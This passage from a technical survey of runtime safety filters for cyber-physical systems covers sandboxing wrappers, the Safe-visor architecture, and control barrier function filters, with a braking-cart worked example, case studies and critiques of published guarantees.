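Sandboxing needs no information about the commands. In computer security, a sandbox isolates an untrusted program from the rest of the machine. In *Sandboxing controllers for cyber-physical systems*, Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues (2011) applied the idea to physical plants by surrounding the untrusted controller with a verified wrapper that takes over the plant when necessary. They argued that verifying the whole system is often impractical, because companies outsource their software, write it without formal models or build systems too large to analyse. Their toolkit generates the wrapper's source code from a model in Simulink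 and Stateflow, two widely used modelling programs.

### Two backward computations

The designer replaces the untrusted controller with the full range of its actuators. For the cart, this means allowing any acceleration from −5 to +5 m/s² at any moment. Two computations then determine when to switch:

1. The first is the backward computation from the previous section, with no time limit. It marks every state that the backup controller can't save, and the unmarked states form a recoverable set.
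2. The second starts from all the marked states and works backwards for one decision interval, this time allowing every command the actuators can execute. The result is the switching set, which contains every state from which the plant could, before the next decision, reach a state that the backup controller can't save.

At each decision, the wrapper checks whether the plant is in the switching set. If it is, the backup controller takes over. If not, the untrusted controller may issue any command until the next decision, because no command can take the plant out of the recoverable set before then. The induction from the previous section therefore gives unbounded-time safety. The second computation can stop after one interval because the wrapper then checks again.

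For the cart with full braking, the first computation marks all states with d < v²/10. In the second, the worst the untrusted controller can do is accelerate at a = 5 m/s² for the whole interval T. The cart covers vT + aT²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + aT, from which it must still be able to stop. With a braking rate of b, the wrapper must switch when the gap is less than

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

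If the wrapper checks every 0.1 seconds, a cart moving at 10 m/s could cover 1.025 m before the next check and reach 10.5 m/s, from which it needs 11.025 m to stop. The switching distance therefore increases from 10 m to 12.05 m. Because this cart accelerates and brakes equally hard, the extra distance simplifies to 2vT + aT², which depends strongly on the time T between checks.

| Decision interval | Switching distance at 5 m/s | Switching distance at 10 m/s |
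|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 2.60 m | 10.20 m |
| 0.1 s | 3.55 m | 12.05 m |
| 0.5 s | 8.75 m | 21.25 m |

The recoverable-set rule also blocks full acceleration below 12.05 m, but it lets the cart coast until the gap is 11 m. The sandbox switches at 12.05 m even if the untrusted controller is already braking, but it protects the cart if the controller starts braking and then accelerates before the next decision.

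Like SOTER, the sandbox needs a release condition, because a single step of full braking from just inside 12.05 m takes the cart out of the switching set.

### Over-approximation and its cost

The cart's switching set has an exact formula, but the switching sets of most plants do not. Bak and colleagues designed their method for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden mode changes, such as a gear shift. Computers can usually only approximate the reachable sets of such systems, so both computations must over-approximate, even though this marks some harmless states as dangerous.

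One way to do this is to divide the states into cells and mark a whole cell if any state in it is dangerous. If the cart's cells are 1 m wide and cover 1 m/s of speed, a cart at 10 m/s shares a cell with carts travelling at almost 11 m/s. Those need 14.35 m, so the wrapper marks every cell up to 15 m and switches there. Cells of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s reduce the switching distance to 12.3 m, but there are 100 times as many of them. Both distances are the best their grids can achieve, since rounding errors can also build up over successive backward steps.

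Bak and colleagues describe this as trading computing time for accuracy. For a plant with four state variables, halving the width of the cells in every direction multiplies their number by 16. If the computing time grew in proportion, a one-hour computation would take 16 hours.

### The sandboxing row of the 2023 table

Miller and colleagues cite the 2011 paper in their table and list sandboxing as lacking all three properties, including unbounded-time safety. The 2011 paper contradicts the safety entry. It argues that the system stays safe if the wrapper switches the first time it detects the plant in the switching set, and cites *Hybrid Cyberphysical System Verification with Simplex Using Discrete Abstractions* (Bak, Greer and Mitra, 2010) for the proof.

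The most likely explanation is that Miller and colleagues group the 2011 paper with methods that switch when a reachable state is unsafe, which is the flawed rule from the previous section. The 2011 method avoids that flaw because its second computation starts from the states that the backup controller can't save.

If the second computation started from the unsafe set, a cart moving at 10 m/s would not brake until it was 1.025 m from the wall, and would hit it at about 9.5 m/s despite full braking. When the computation starts from the states marked by the first one, the cart brakes at 12.05 m and does not crash. The term "time-bounded reachability" in the 2011 abstract may have added to the confusion, although the time limit applies only to the second computation. Unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause, since Sayan Mitra co-wrote both papers.

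The experiments of Miller and colleagues don't settle the matter either. The reachability-based method they compared against failed in only one reported case, a variation of the simplest scenario, in which one vehicle follows another. In that scenario the method checked against a recoverable set, and Miller and colleagues prove that such a rule is safe if the plant starts inside the set. The failure therefore suggests that the test broke one of the proof's assumptions, and is not evidence against the 2011 method.

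The safety entry should therefore be "Yes", under these conditions:

- **Sound over-approximation.** Both computations must include every dangerous state. One missing cell can leave a gap through which the plant passes without triggering a switch.
- **An accurate plant model.** If the cart's motor can deliver 6 m/s² instead of 5, a cart that just passes the check at 12.05 m could reach 10.6 m/s by the next decision with 11.02 m left. It would then hit the wall at about 1.5 m/s.
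- **No hardware failure.** The sensors, the brakes and the computer running the wrapper must all work. If the wrapper missed one decision, the same cart could accelerate for 0.2 seconds and would hit the wall at about 4.6 m/s. SOTER, which allows for a second interval, would have switched at 14.2 m.

The other two entries are right. The method cannot express any goal besides safety, and it needs a model of the plant and the backup controller, but not of the untrusted controller.

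### Random disturbances and the Safe-visor architecture

The first backward computation can allow for disturbances with known limits, such as braking that varies between 4 and 5 m/s². But engineers often model wind or sensor error as Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, although large disturbances are extremely rare. For most plants, some sequence of disturbances would then make the backup controller fail from any state, so the computation would mark every state as dangerous.

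The designer can still limit the probability of failure. In *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2019) proposed doing this with an architecture called Safe-visor, which consists of a safety advisor and a supervisor. The advisor is a backup controller that minimises the probability of reaching the unsafe set. The supervisor decides at each step whether the plant executes the untrusted controller's command or the advisor's.

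The designer chooses ρ, the highest acceptable probability of reaching the unsafe set during a run of H steps. A program divides the states and commands into cells and computes T(y | x, u), the probability that the plant moves from cell x to cell y under command u. It then works backwards from the end of the run. Let V_n(x) be the lowest achievable probability of failing within n steps from x. It is always 1 in the unsafe set, and V_0 is 0 elsewhere. For safe cells,

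V_{n+1}(x) = min over u of the sum over y of T(y | x, u) V_n(y)

The advisor uses the command that achieves this minimum. The program stores all the values in advance, so the advisor only has to look them up.

#### The acceptance test

After k steps, the supervisor accepts a proposed command if

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k) × (1 − F) ≥ 1 − ρ

Here p₁ is the probability that the first step would end in the unsafe set, given the state and command at the time, and p₂, p₃ and so on are the same probability for the later steps already taken. F is the probability of failing at any time in the rest of the run if the plant executes the proposed command once and then follows the advisor.

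Suppose ρ is 1 percent and the product for the past steps is 0.996. A command with F = 0.5 percent gives 0.996 × 0.995 = 0.991, so the supervisor accepts it. With F = 0.7 percent, the result is 0.989 and the supervisor rejects the command.

Safe-visor counts past risks, even those the plant has survived, because ρ applies to the whole run. If the untrusted controller proposed a command with a 0.9 percent risk at each of 40 steps, a test that counted only future risk could accept them all, and the plant would fail in about 30 percent of runs. Safe-visor rejects the second such command, because 0.991 × 0.991 is less than 0.99.

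#### A gap in the proof

Zhong and colleagues state a theorem that this test keeps the probability of failure within H steps at or below ρ. A two-step run with ρ = 10 percent is a counterexample. The untrusted controller's first command has a 5 percent risk of immediate failure. Otherwise it leads, with equal probability, to a good state or to a bad one where every command, including the advisor's, fails 10 percent of the time. The supervisor calculates a total risk of 9.75 percent and accepts the command.

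In the good state, the untrusted controller proposes another command with a 5 percent risk. The test gives 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the supervisor accepts again. In the bad state it rejects every proposal, but the advisor still fails 10 percent of the time. Overall, the plant fails in 12.1 percent of runs.

The first decision was acceptable only because the good state offset the bad one, and after the second decision it no longer did. The published proof assumes that the product in the test is at least 1 − ρ on every path, but the test ensures this only when the supervisor accepts a command. In the bad state the product is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Designers should therefore treat ρ as a target and use simulation to check whether the system meets it.

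#### A heated room

In one case study, Safe-visor had to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for six hours, with a failure probability of at most 1 percent. It was −1 °C outside, and the untrusted controller left the heater off. The six hours were divided into 40 steps of nine minutes, and random disturbances had a standard deviation of 0.2 °C per step.

| Controller | Runs that stayed between 19 and 21 °C |
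|---|---|
| Untrusted controller alone | 0% |
| Safe-visor | 99.02% |
| Advisor alone | 99.18% |

These figures each come from a million simulated runs, in which Safe-visor met the target. The supervisor accepted 19.12 percent of the untrusted controller's commands and needed about 33 microseconds per decision.

The room's equation explains the low acceptance rate. With the heater off, a room at 20.5 °C cools to about 20.0 °C in one step, with almost no risk of falling below 19 °C. A room at 20 °C cools to about 19.5 °C, and the risk is then about 0.36 percent. One such step would use more than a third of the 1 percent risk budget for the whole run, and the advisor alone already uses 0.82 percentage points of it.

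#### The horizon of the bound

The target applies for only H steps, because under Gaussian noise even the advisor's probability of failure grows with the length of the run. Zhong and colleagues therefore choose H as the largest number of steps for which the advisor keeps the risk at or below ρ from every safe cell. In a second study, of road traffic density, a target of 0.05 percent gave an H of 8,186 steps, or 13.64 hours.

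An operator can start a new run when one ends, but each run adds another risk of failure. Four six-hour runs a day, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, give a 3.9 percent chance of at least one failure per day. This hardly matters if failure means a chilly room, but it would be unacceptable for an aircraft.

### Closer models and hostile surroundings

The original target applied only to the model made of cells. The real plant can behave differently, because it is rarely at the exact point that represents its cell. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) added a bound on this difference. At each step, the outputs of the plant and the model must stay within a distance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The supervisor first rejects any command that would break this relation, then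 estimates the risk as before, allowing for ε and δ. In long runs, δ has to be tiny or zero, because with δ = 1 percent, the guaranteed chance that the plant and the model are still within ε after 100 steps is only 37 percent.

The extended version also handles rules that depend on earlier events. In a simulated electric motor, the rotation speed had to stay between 1.5π and 2.5π radians per second, but once it came close to 2π, it had to stay within a narrower range. The untrusted controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Each run lasted seven minutes, or 21,000 steps, and the target failure probability was 0.1 percent.

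The network alone broke the rules in every run. With Safe-visor, the supervisor still accepted 84.73 percent of the network's commands, but none of 100,000 runs broke the rules, so the true failure rate is very probably below 0.003 percent. A finer grid gave a tighter bound but slowed decisions from an average of 0.24 milliseconds with 100 cells to 0.50 with 3,600.

Random noise is a poor model for another driver, who may react to what the plant does. *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) adds an opponent that chooses its action after seeing the controller's command. The advisor now minimises the probability of failure when the opponent makes the choice most likely to cause it, much as the shields described later solve games on finite models. The stated bound covers every opponent strategy, again over a finite horizon. Both later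 versions multiply the same two factors in their acceptance tests, so the two-step counterexample also applies to them.

The test case was a quadrotor that had to stay within 0.5 m of a moving ground vehicle along each of two axes for one minute, or 600 steps. The target was a failure probability of 1 percent for each axis, so the combined risk could be up to 2 percent. In 100,000 simulated runs, the untrusted controller chose commands at random and the supervisor accepted about 70 percent of them. Every run was safe with Safe-visor, and none was safe without it. However, the ground vehicle also moved at random, so these runs did not test its worst-case behaviour.

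On a real quadrotor whose untrusted controller included a neural network, the supervisor accepted only 2.5 percent of commands on one axis and 8 percent on the other. Zhong and colleagues explain that the network performed worse than in simulation because the model used for training did not match the real system. The quadrotor stayed within its limits, but the advisor was flying it almost all the time. A low acceptance rate in operation can therefore mean that the untrusted controller needs retraining.

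### How a small risk per step compounds

Designers sometimes state a risk per step instead of per run, which can make a system look much safer than it is. If each step has a probability p of failure, whatever happened before, the chance of completing n steps without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that makes one decision per step and ten decisions a second takes 864,000 steps a day. If the risk is one in a million per step, the chance of a day without failure is about 42 percent.

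| Time in operation | Chance of no failure at one in a million per step |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96.5% |
| 1 day | 42% |
| 1 week | 0.24% |

For a 99 percent chance of staying safe, the risk per step has to be below about one in 86 million over a day and about one in 31 billion over a year. No constant risk above zero gives unbounded-time safety, because the chance of staying safe shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows.

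The total risk can stay limited if the risk per step falls quickly enough. This happens when the plant can reach a state that noise can't disturb, such as a cart standing still with its brakes locked, which adds no further risk. A heated room or a hovering quadrotor has no such state.

A small extra margin can greatly reduce the risk if the noise is Gaussian. Suppose the cart's stopping distance varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. To limit the risk of hitting the wall to one in a million per stop, the sandbox has to switch 1.9 m earlier, at 13.95 m instead of 12.05 m. Another 0.34 m lowers the risk to one in 100 million. But the calculation depends on events too rare to show up in any practical number of test stops. If an icy patch turns up once in 10,000 stops and adds 3 m to the stopping distance, the risk is far higher than calculated with either margin.

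## Correcting commands with a control barrier function

The filters described so far correct the untrusted controller by switching to the backup controller. Active set invariance filtering makes smaller corrections, such as turning full acceleration into gentle braking, by applying the nearest command that satisfies a condition on a control barrier function.

### The barrier condition

Let h(x) be a function of the state that is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside it. One way to keep the plant in the set is to require that h not decrease whenever it equals zero, which is Nagumo's condition. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a filter can't use this condition directly. It applies only exactly on the boundary, which a plant controlled in steps would usually cross between one step and the next.

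The barrier condition applies everywhere in the set. Write ḣ for the rate at which h changes under command u. The condition is

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Deep inside the set h is large, so it may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all.

To see why this keeps the plant in the set forever, consider the product e^(αt) h. Its rate of change is e^(αt) (ḣ + αh), which the condition keeps at or above zero. The product therefore never drops below its starting value, so

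h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt)

If h starts at or above zero, it never falls below zero. The proof needs no lookahead and assumes nothing about the untrusted controller. With α = 1 per second, h can lose at most 63 percent of its value in any one second. Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, regard this limit on how fast the plant can approach the boundary as the main attraction of barrier functions, since Nagumo's condition is enough to show that the plant can stay in the set.

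### Finding the nearest permitted command

For many vehicles and robots, the equations of motion have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, which engineers call "control-affine". The command enters only through multiplication by g(x), so the barrier condition becomes a linear inequality in u:

a(x)·u + b(x) ≥ 0, with a = ∇h·g and b = ∇h·f + αh

Here ∇h is the gradient of h, which gives its slope along each state variable. If u_des is the untrusted controller's command, the filter solves this problem at every step:

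minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to a(x)·u + b(x) ≥ 0 and the actuator limits

This is a quadratic program: its objective is quadratic and its constraints are linear. Computers solve small ones in well under a millisecond. With one barrier and when no actuator limit applies, the solution has a formula. If u_des satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies u_des − a(a·u_des + b)/‖a‖², which satisfies the inequality with equality. When the plant is not control-affine, the program can become non-convex, and Jäger and colleagues note that it is then difficult to guarantee an answer before the deadline.

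Hobbs and colleagues state two requirements for the guarantee. Commands that satisfy the constraint must keep the plant in the set, and at every state in the set at least one available command must satisfy the constraint. The proof above establishes the first requirement. The second is harder to meet and depends on h, α and the actuators.

### The cart's barrier

For the cart, take h = d − v²/10, the gap minus the stopping distance. (When the cart stands still or rolls away, h is simply d.) The gap shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u, so

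ḣ = −v − vu/5

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for u gives the highest permitted acceleration:

u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1)

Full braking makes ḣ zero, which satisfies the condition at every state in the set, whatever α is. The function is therefore a valid barrier for a cart that can brake at 5 m/s².

At 12.05 m from the wall and 10 m/s, h is 2.05. With α = 1, the acceleration limit is 5(0.205 − 1), or about −4 m/s², so the filter requires braking at about 4 m/s². With α = 10, the limit is 5.25 m/s², which is more than the motor can deliver, so the filter does not change the command.

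| Gap at 10 m/s | Highest acceleration with α = 1 | Highest acceleration with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | +5 m/s² | +5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 0 | +5 m/s² |
| 15 m | −2.5 m/s² | +5 m/s² |
| 12.05 m | −4.0 m/s² | +5 m/s² |
| 11 m | −4.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

With α = 1, the filter starts to limit acceleration 30 m from the wall and tightens the limit gradually. With α = 10, it does nothing until 12 m, and then the limit drops from full acceleration to full braking within 2 m. Both filters protect the same set, but the one with α = 10 is much more permissive inside it. If a filter intervenes too early, the designer should therefore check α before looking for a larger safe set.

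### Barriers that do not work

Suppose a designer uses the rule of thumb that the speed in metres per second must not exceed the gap in metres. The corresponding function is h = d − v. Under this rule, a cart moving at 15 m/s counts as safe when it is 15 m from the wall, although it needs 22.5 m to stop. Even under full braking, it would hit the wall at 8.7 m/s.

The barrier condition for this function is u ≤ α(d − v) − v. At 15 m and 15 m/s, it requires braking at 15 m/s², three times what the brakes can deliver, so the program has no solution. On the boundary of this set, the cart can brake hard enough to meet the condition only at speeds up to 5 m/s.

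The warning may also come too late. With α = 10, the filter lets the cart coast at 15 m/s until it is 16.5 m from the wall, 6 m past the last point where full braking could stop it in time. With α = 1, the program becomes infeasible at 25 m, when full braking can still stop the cart in time. A small α can therefore keep tests from revealing a bad barrier if the software brakes fully whenever the program has no solution.

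A function can also pass the test for available commands without guaranteeing safety. For the cart, h = d + 1 − v²/10 is easy to keep non-negative, but it allows the cart to go up to 1 m into the wall. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) calls such a function an "unsafe CBF". A reviewer has to check both that the set where h ≥ 0 contains no unsafe states and that the actuators can keep the plant inside it.

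### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee of unbounded-time safety rests on four conditions:

- The barrier is valid under the actuators' limits.
- The program has a solution at every step, with all its constraints taken together.
- The filter updates the command often enough.
- The error in the plant model stays within a known bound, and the barrier allows for it.

#### Position limits and conflicting constraints

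Safety requirements are often about position, while commands change acceleration. If the designer takes h = d for the cart, then ḣ = −v, which does not contain the command, so the filter has nothing to correct. A high-order barrier solves this by applying the barrier condition twice. The designer first requires ḣ + α₁h ≥ 0, which for the cart means v ≤ α₁d. The designer then treats α₁d − v as a new barrier with its own constant α₂, and obtains

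u ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v

With α₁ = 1, the new barrier is d − v, the rule of thumb that failed. The construction makes the condition depend on the command but ignores the brakes' limits. On the boundary the cart must be able to brake at α₁v, so for a top speed of 20 m/s, α₁ can be at most 0.25. At that value, the filter keeps 40 m clear at 10 m/s, four times the stopping distance. A high-order barrier is easy to derive, but under tight actuator limits it can require a lot of extra room.

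Barriers can also conflict with one another. If a second cart follows close behind, its barrier might require the first cart to accelerate at 1 m/s² or more while the wall's barrier requires it to brake at 2 m/s² or more. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find such conflicts before deployment for plants with linear equations and safety limits that are linear in the state.

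When all the barriers act on one quantity, such as acceleration, each sets either a lower or an upper bound on it, and the actuator limits add their own. The program has a solution exactly when no lower bound exceeds any upper bound. Mousavi and colleagues turn these comparisons into a linear program that certifies a whole region of states at once and selects suitable constants for the last stage of each high-order barrier. Within the admissible set, raising such a constant can only relax its constraint. The analysis also identifies conflicts that remain whatever the values of these constants. The designer then has to change the requirements, the actuators or the constants of earlier stages.

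#### Time between decisions

The proof assumes that the condition holds at every instant, but a real filter checks it only once per step. When the cart is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the filter with α = 10 permits full acceleration. After one 0.1-second step, the cart has 10.975 m left but needs 11.025 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.7 m/s. With α = 20, the filter would permit full acceleration even at 11 m, and the cart would hit the wall at 3.2 m/s.

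The filter can also fail at standstill, because at v = 0 the command disappears from ḣ and every command satisfies the barrier condition. If the cart stands 4 cm from the wall, the filter permits full acceleration for one step. After that step, the cart is 1.5 cm from the wall but needs 2.5 cm to stop. For this cart, 5 cm of extra clearance covers both failures, provided α is at most 10 and the software brakes fully whenever the program has no solution.

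Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, found the same kind of failure in a model identified from quadrotor data. The safe set was an ellipse, and along one line through it the command had no effect on ḣ. The plant left the set when its path crossed that line, even though the filter made 1,000 decisions a second. They propose three remedies:

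- The filter can add a penalty that pulls the command towards a known safe controller as the command's effect on ḣ fades.
- The designer can shift or rotate the safe set so that the filter goes inactive only where the untrusted controller is known to be harmless, and then verify the new barrier.
- The designer can replace the curved boundary with several flat ones, chosen so that the command always affects them.

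*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) also uses several barriers and derives an upper bound on the time between decisions that keeps the plant safe.

A more direct solution is to write the condition for whole time steps, as h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(present state), with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 this only requires the next state to be in the set, which is the test that the recoverable-set rule uses. However, writing the condition for whole steps usually makes the constraint nonlinear in the command, so the program takes longer to solve.

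#### Errors in the model

If the track is wet and full braking gives only 4 m/s², a cart that reaches the boundary at 10 m/s hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. Engineers could identify the cause from a log of h, because h would initially fall at 2 m/s, whereas the model predicts that it stays constant under full braking.

A robust barrier requires the condition to hold for the worst disturbance within stated bounds. If wet patches can reduce any braking command by up to a fifth, the designer uses h = d − v²/8. At 15 m and 10 m/s with α = 1, the filter then requires braking at 3.75 m/s² instead of 2.5. Where the disturbance acts separately from the command, as wind does, *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* describes a method that needs little computation. The computer tries the extreme values of the disturbance, picks the one that lowers h fastest, and then solves an ordinary quadratic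 program, which can run more than 100 times a second.

### Building the barrier from a backup controller

For most plants, nobody can write down a function like d − v²/10. The implicit version of active set invariance filtering avoids this problem by predicting a recovery from the plant's current state, as the run-time reachability checks do. Its safe set contains all states from which a backup controller keeps the plant out of every unsafe state and, within a fixed time, brings it into a small backup set where it can keep it.

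At each step the computer simulates the backup controller from the present state and calculates how much each predicted state would move if the present state changed slightly. Hobbs and colleagues obtain these sensitivities by solving a second differential equation alongside the simulation. The filter uses them to calculate how a command would change the whole predicted recovery, and it applies the barrier condition to the safety margin at each predicted moment and to the final state.

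With full braking as the cart's backup, the predicted gap t seconds from now is d − vt + 2.5t². A command u changes this prediction at the rate −v − ut. The barrier condition for that moment is therefore

−v − ut ≥ −α(d − vt + 2.5t²)

The predicted cart stops at t = v/5. Substituting this time gives u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1), with h = d − v²/10. The simulation produces the same limit as the hand-made barrier, without anyone having to derive the stopping distance.

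The conditions for earlier moments can leave the program without a solution. At t = 0 the condition does not depend on the command and becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 1, a cart moving at 5 m/s fails it at 3 m from the wall, although it needs only 2.5 m to stop. The filter can then safely hand over to the backup controller, which has just stopped the cart in simulation. An explicit barrier needs no backup controller, but it lacks this fallback unless the designer adds one.

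*Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan, 2022) extended the method to plants with disturbances. Its filter predicts a box that contains every state the plant could reach under the backup controller, and finds the time at which this box lies deepest inside the backup set. It needs only one barrier condition, for that time. If the optimization program has no solution, the filter applies the backup command.

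They tested the filter on two quadrotors moving in a vertical plane, with eight state variables in total. An unsafe controller sent both to the same point, and the filter kept them apart. Computing the boxes took less than 5 milliseconds and solving the program took less than 1 millisecond, so the filter ran 100 times a second on small onboard computers. A barrier would have been awkward to design by hand, because at hover the command has no immediate effect on a quadrotor's sideways acceleration.

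### Chattering and how it shows

Barrier filters can give smooth commands, as the cart's table for α = 1 suggests, but measurement errors near the boundary can make them chatter. In the cart's formula, an error of e metres in the measured gap shifts the permitted acceleration by 5αe/v. With α = 10 and an error of 5 cm, the shift is 0.25 m/s² at 10 m/s, which passengers would hardly notice. At 0.25 m/s it is 10 m/s², the whole range from full braking to full acceleration. With α = 1, the shift is a tenth as large at any given speed.

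The cart is therefore most likely to chatter when it approaches the wall slowly, and a controller that keeps commanding acceleration will bring it to that state. Slow sampling also causes chatter, even without sensor noise. The filter permits a large command because the command has little effect on h at that moment, then has to correct the result one step later.

In a log, chattering appears as a constraint that is active at one step and inactive at the next. The executed command jumps between the untrusted controller's command and the limit, while h stays near a small value. On the machine, chattering causes juddering, hot actuators and early wear. Engineers can find the cause by replaying the episode in simulation. The cause is sampling if shorter steps remove the jumps. If perfect measurements remove them, the cause is noise, and a smaller α or a better state estimate will help.

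### Nearest now or best over time

The quadratic program minimises only the change to the present command, regardless of what that choice will require later. Suppose the cart coasts towards the wall at 10 m/s and the untrusted controller never brakes. If the filter intervenes as late as possible, it brakes at 5 m/s² for two seconds, starting 10 m from the wall. The squared change to the command, summed over time, is then 25 × 2 = 50. Braking at 2.5 m/s² from 20 m takes twice as long but halves this total to 6.25 × 4 = 25.

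Repeated small corrections can also leave the plant stuck. If a robot's target lies directly behind an obstacle, the permitted command nearest to "straight ahead" may be to stop, and the robot then waits there forever. The filter guarantees that the robot stays safe, but not that it reaches the target. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, list such unwanted resting points among the side effects of barrier filters, along with endless cycles and paths that grow without bound. To address these effects in linear plants, they tune the untrusted controller and the filter together by simulating whole runs. In obstacle-avoidance experiments, this removed unwanted resting points while the plant stayed in the safe set.

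Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, add the missing objective to the filter. They train a neural network to estimate, for each state, the lowest possible total of future squared changes to commands. The filter penalises a command if its squared change plus the estimate for the next state exceeds the estimate for the present state. The barrier condition remains a strict constraint, so an inaccurate network can make the filter inefficient but not unsafe.

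The test used a simulated quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles from 100 starting states. It compared the new filter with an ordinary barrier filter, one that steers towards a learned estimate of the best task command, and a predictive filter that plans 15 steps ahead.

| Filter | Mean total intervention cost | Mean computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
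| Barrier filter with learned task command | 188.8 | 0.50 ms |
| Barrier filter with learned future cost | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| 15-step predictive filter | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

All four kept the quadrotor safe and reached the goal in every run. In one run, the untrusted controller's first command was permitted, so the ordinary filter let it through, while the new filter changed it slightly. Over the whole run, the new filter used 57 percent less effort than the ordinary one, and it kept the quadrotor at least 22 cm from the obstacles, compared with 6 cm for the ordinary filter.

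Unlike an ordinary barrier filter, this one relies on a network that learns the future cost for one particular untrusted controller. An engineer who changes the controller keeps the safety guarantee but has to retrain the network to be sure of the lower cost. Every run used the same obstacles, and Autenrieb and colleagues do not prove that their filter always beats the ordinary one, although they derive a bound that can confirm an improvement after a run.

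*Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (2026) instead builds safety into a long-run cost that grows without limit as the plant nears the boundary. Designers can also leave long-run goals to the untrusted controller and optimise it with the filter in place. Hsu and colleagues show that no safe controller can outperform this combination if the filter is the most permissive one. The cart's filter with α = 1 is not the most permissive, since it blocks many commands that would keep the cart in the largest safe set.

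Miller and colleagues gave active set invariance filtering a "No" for optimality in 2023, which is therefore right for the standard program. Their "Yes" for safety holds under the four conditions above. Their "No" for "model-free" is also right because the program needs f and g. Learned barriers reduce that need but weaken the guarantee.

### Where barriers and Hamilton–Jacobi values coincide

The Hamilton–Jacobi value V is the smallest future margin under the best possible control. Computers find it by working backwards on a grid. For the cart, V is the same function as the barrier, which is d − v²/10 as the cart approaches the wall and d otherwise. More generally, *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the infinite-time value function is differentiable throughout its safe set, it is a valid barrier for the largest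 safe set. The best command never lets V fall, so it always satisfies the barrier condition, which lets V fall a little.

Any other barrier protects either the same set or a smaller one, because the system can't be kept safe from any state outside the largest safe set. *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis* (Li, 2021) describes the barrier's set as typically an inner approximation of the largest one. The high-order barrier that kept 40 m clear is an extreme example of a smaller set.

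Even when the functions are the same, engineers use them differently. The control that maximises V would brake the cart fully even 100 m from the wall, since any other command reduces the margin. Reachability-based filters therefore usually switch to this control only when V is almost zero, which makes the change abrupt. The barrier condition uses the same V to limit commands gradually. *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering for Safe, Fair, and Efficient Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses a computed value function in this way for several vehicles, and *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes minimal steering with a learned value function as an alternative to hard switching.

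V is often not differentiable. For example, a robot heading for a pillar can sometimes dodge left or right, and where both options are equally good, V has a crease and no gradient. Hirsch and colleagues handle such cases with a weaker barrier condition, which applies to smooth functions that touch h from above. A function with creases can satisfy this condition, and the maximum of two such barriers is also a barrier, so a designer can combine a barrier for dodging left with one for dodging right.

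They then prove that the functions satisfying this weaker condition are exactly the time-independent members of a family that Choi and colleagues had introduced, called control barrier-value functions. For a plant without disturbances and a long horizon, such a function is

B(x) = max over controls of min over times s ≥ 0 of e^(γs) l(x(s))

where l is the immediate margin, such as the cart's gap, and γ plays the role of α. The factor e^(γs) gives later margins more weight, so a margin that shrinks slowly enough does not lower B. At γ = 0, B is the ordinary value V.

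For the cart at 20 m and 10 m/s, V is 10, and the barrier condition with α = 1 permits no acceleration. With γ = 1, B is 20, the full gap, because braking can keep the gap from shrinking faster than the permitted rate. The barrier condition for B is −10 ≥ −20, which holds for every command. Both functions protect the largest safe set, but at the same rate B leaves the untrusted controller more freedom inside it.

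Hirsch and colleagues prove the equivalence only for plants without disturbances and for states where h is strictly positive. They also give an example in which a valid barrier exists but no smoothly varying controller can respect it. In the example, a point on a line can only move left or right at speed 1 and must stay between −1 and 1. A controller that varies smoothly with position can't change the point's direction, because that would require intermediate speeds that aren't available, so the point eventually leaves the interval.

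*A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) adds that every control barrier function is also the value function of a discounted problem that works forwards in time, and that any command satisfying the barrier condition is optimal for that problem. Because that problem's cost measures only safety, this does not make the filter optimal for passengers.

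For a plant with few state variables, a designer can compute V or B on a grid and use it in the quadratic program, which gives both the largest safe set and gradual corrections. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) calls the difficulty of constructing a valid barrier a well-known drawback of the method. This difficulty is greatest for plants too large for a grid. For these plants, the backup-based construction is usually the easiest to justify, because its set is at least as large as the backup set and the designer can enlarge it by improving the backup controller.

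## Building a shield by solving a safety game

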